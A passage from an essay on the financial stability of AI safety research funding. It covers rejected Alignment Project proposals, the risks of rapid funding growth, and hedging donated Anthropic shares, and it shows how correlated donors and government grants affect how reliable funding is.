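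The Alignment Project's first round suggests that things have partly changed since then. If only one in ten of the roughly 740 proposals it rejected deserved money, that would be about 74 projects, or some £33 million at the fund's average grant. The UK AI Security Institute hasn't published the rejected proposals or their scores, so nobody outside it can tell whether one in ten is too high or too low.

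Money can also cause harm if it arrives too fast. A laboratory with eight good researchers that receives enough money for 40 has to recruit, find managers and maintain its standards all at once. If the next year's gift depends on a share price that has fallen, the laboratory may have to dismiss many of the new staff. An intermediary can slow the funding by committing the same sum over four years instead of one, and paying early only when the laboratory shows that it can use the money.

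There is a case for existing donors to give sooner. In December 2025 Kaufman reasoned that if the charities he supported would soon receive a lot of money, his own donations were worth more before it arrived. For example, a $50,000 grant that lets a new group hire its first manager in 2026 could allow it to use $500,000 well in 2027. The risk is that the donor spends everything and the larger funding never comes.

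### Ways to weaken the tie

A fund that sells donated shares on receipt and puts the money into cash and bonds can pay the grants it has promised whatever happens to AI. For example, a fund that receives $100 million of Anthropic shares and plans to grant $20 million a year for five years can cover all five years if it sells at once. If it keeps the shares and the price halves after the first year's grants, the remaining $80 million becomes $40 million, enough for two more years. If the price doubles instead, the fund has enough for eight more years. A fund that accepts the case for mission hedging could sell enough shares to cover the grants it has promised and keep the rest for grants it hasn't yet promised.

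Irrevocable gifts protect researchers from a donor who changes their mind. If a co-founder of Anthropic moved pledged shares into an independent charity, grantees could plan around the gift, as far as the lock-up allows. But a charity that holds donated shares has a financial interest in the company. The unnamed nonprofit that received Tuna and Moskovitz's Anthropic stake, for example, may still have more to spend when the company's value rises, and outsiders can't find out whether it has sold the shares.

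Having many small donors makes funding more stable only if their wealth doesn't all depend on the same thing. Suppose ten donors give equal amounts on average, and each one's giving typically varies by 50% from year to year. If they vary independently, the total varies by only about 16%. If they are closely linked, with a correlation of 0.8, it varies by about 45%, which is hardly better than relying on one donor. Ten Anthropic engineers are much closer to the second case. Donors outside AI, such as teachers, dentists and retired civil servants, would add more stability per dollar, but it would take 2,000 of them giving $500 each to match one engineer's $1 million.

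Government funding is the least tied to AI share prices because it comes from taxes on the whole economy. It depends on politics instead and can stop, as the Alignment Project's missing second round shows. Even so, a laboratory that gets half its budget from a government and half from AI shareholders would probably survive losing either, because an election and a stock-market crash seldom have the same cause.
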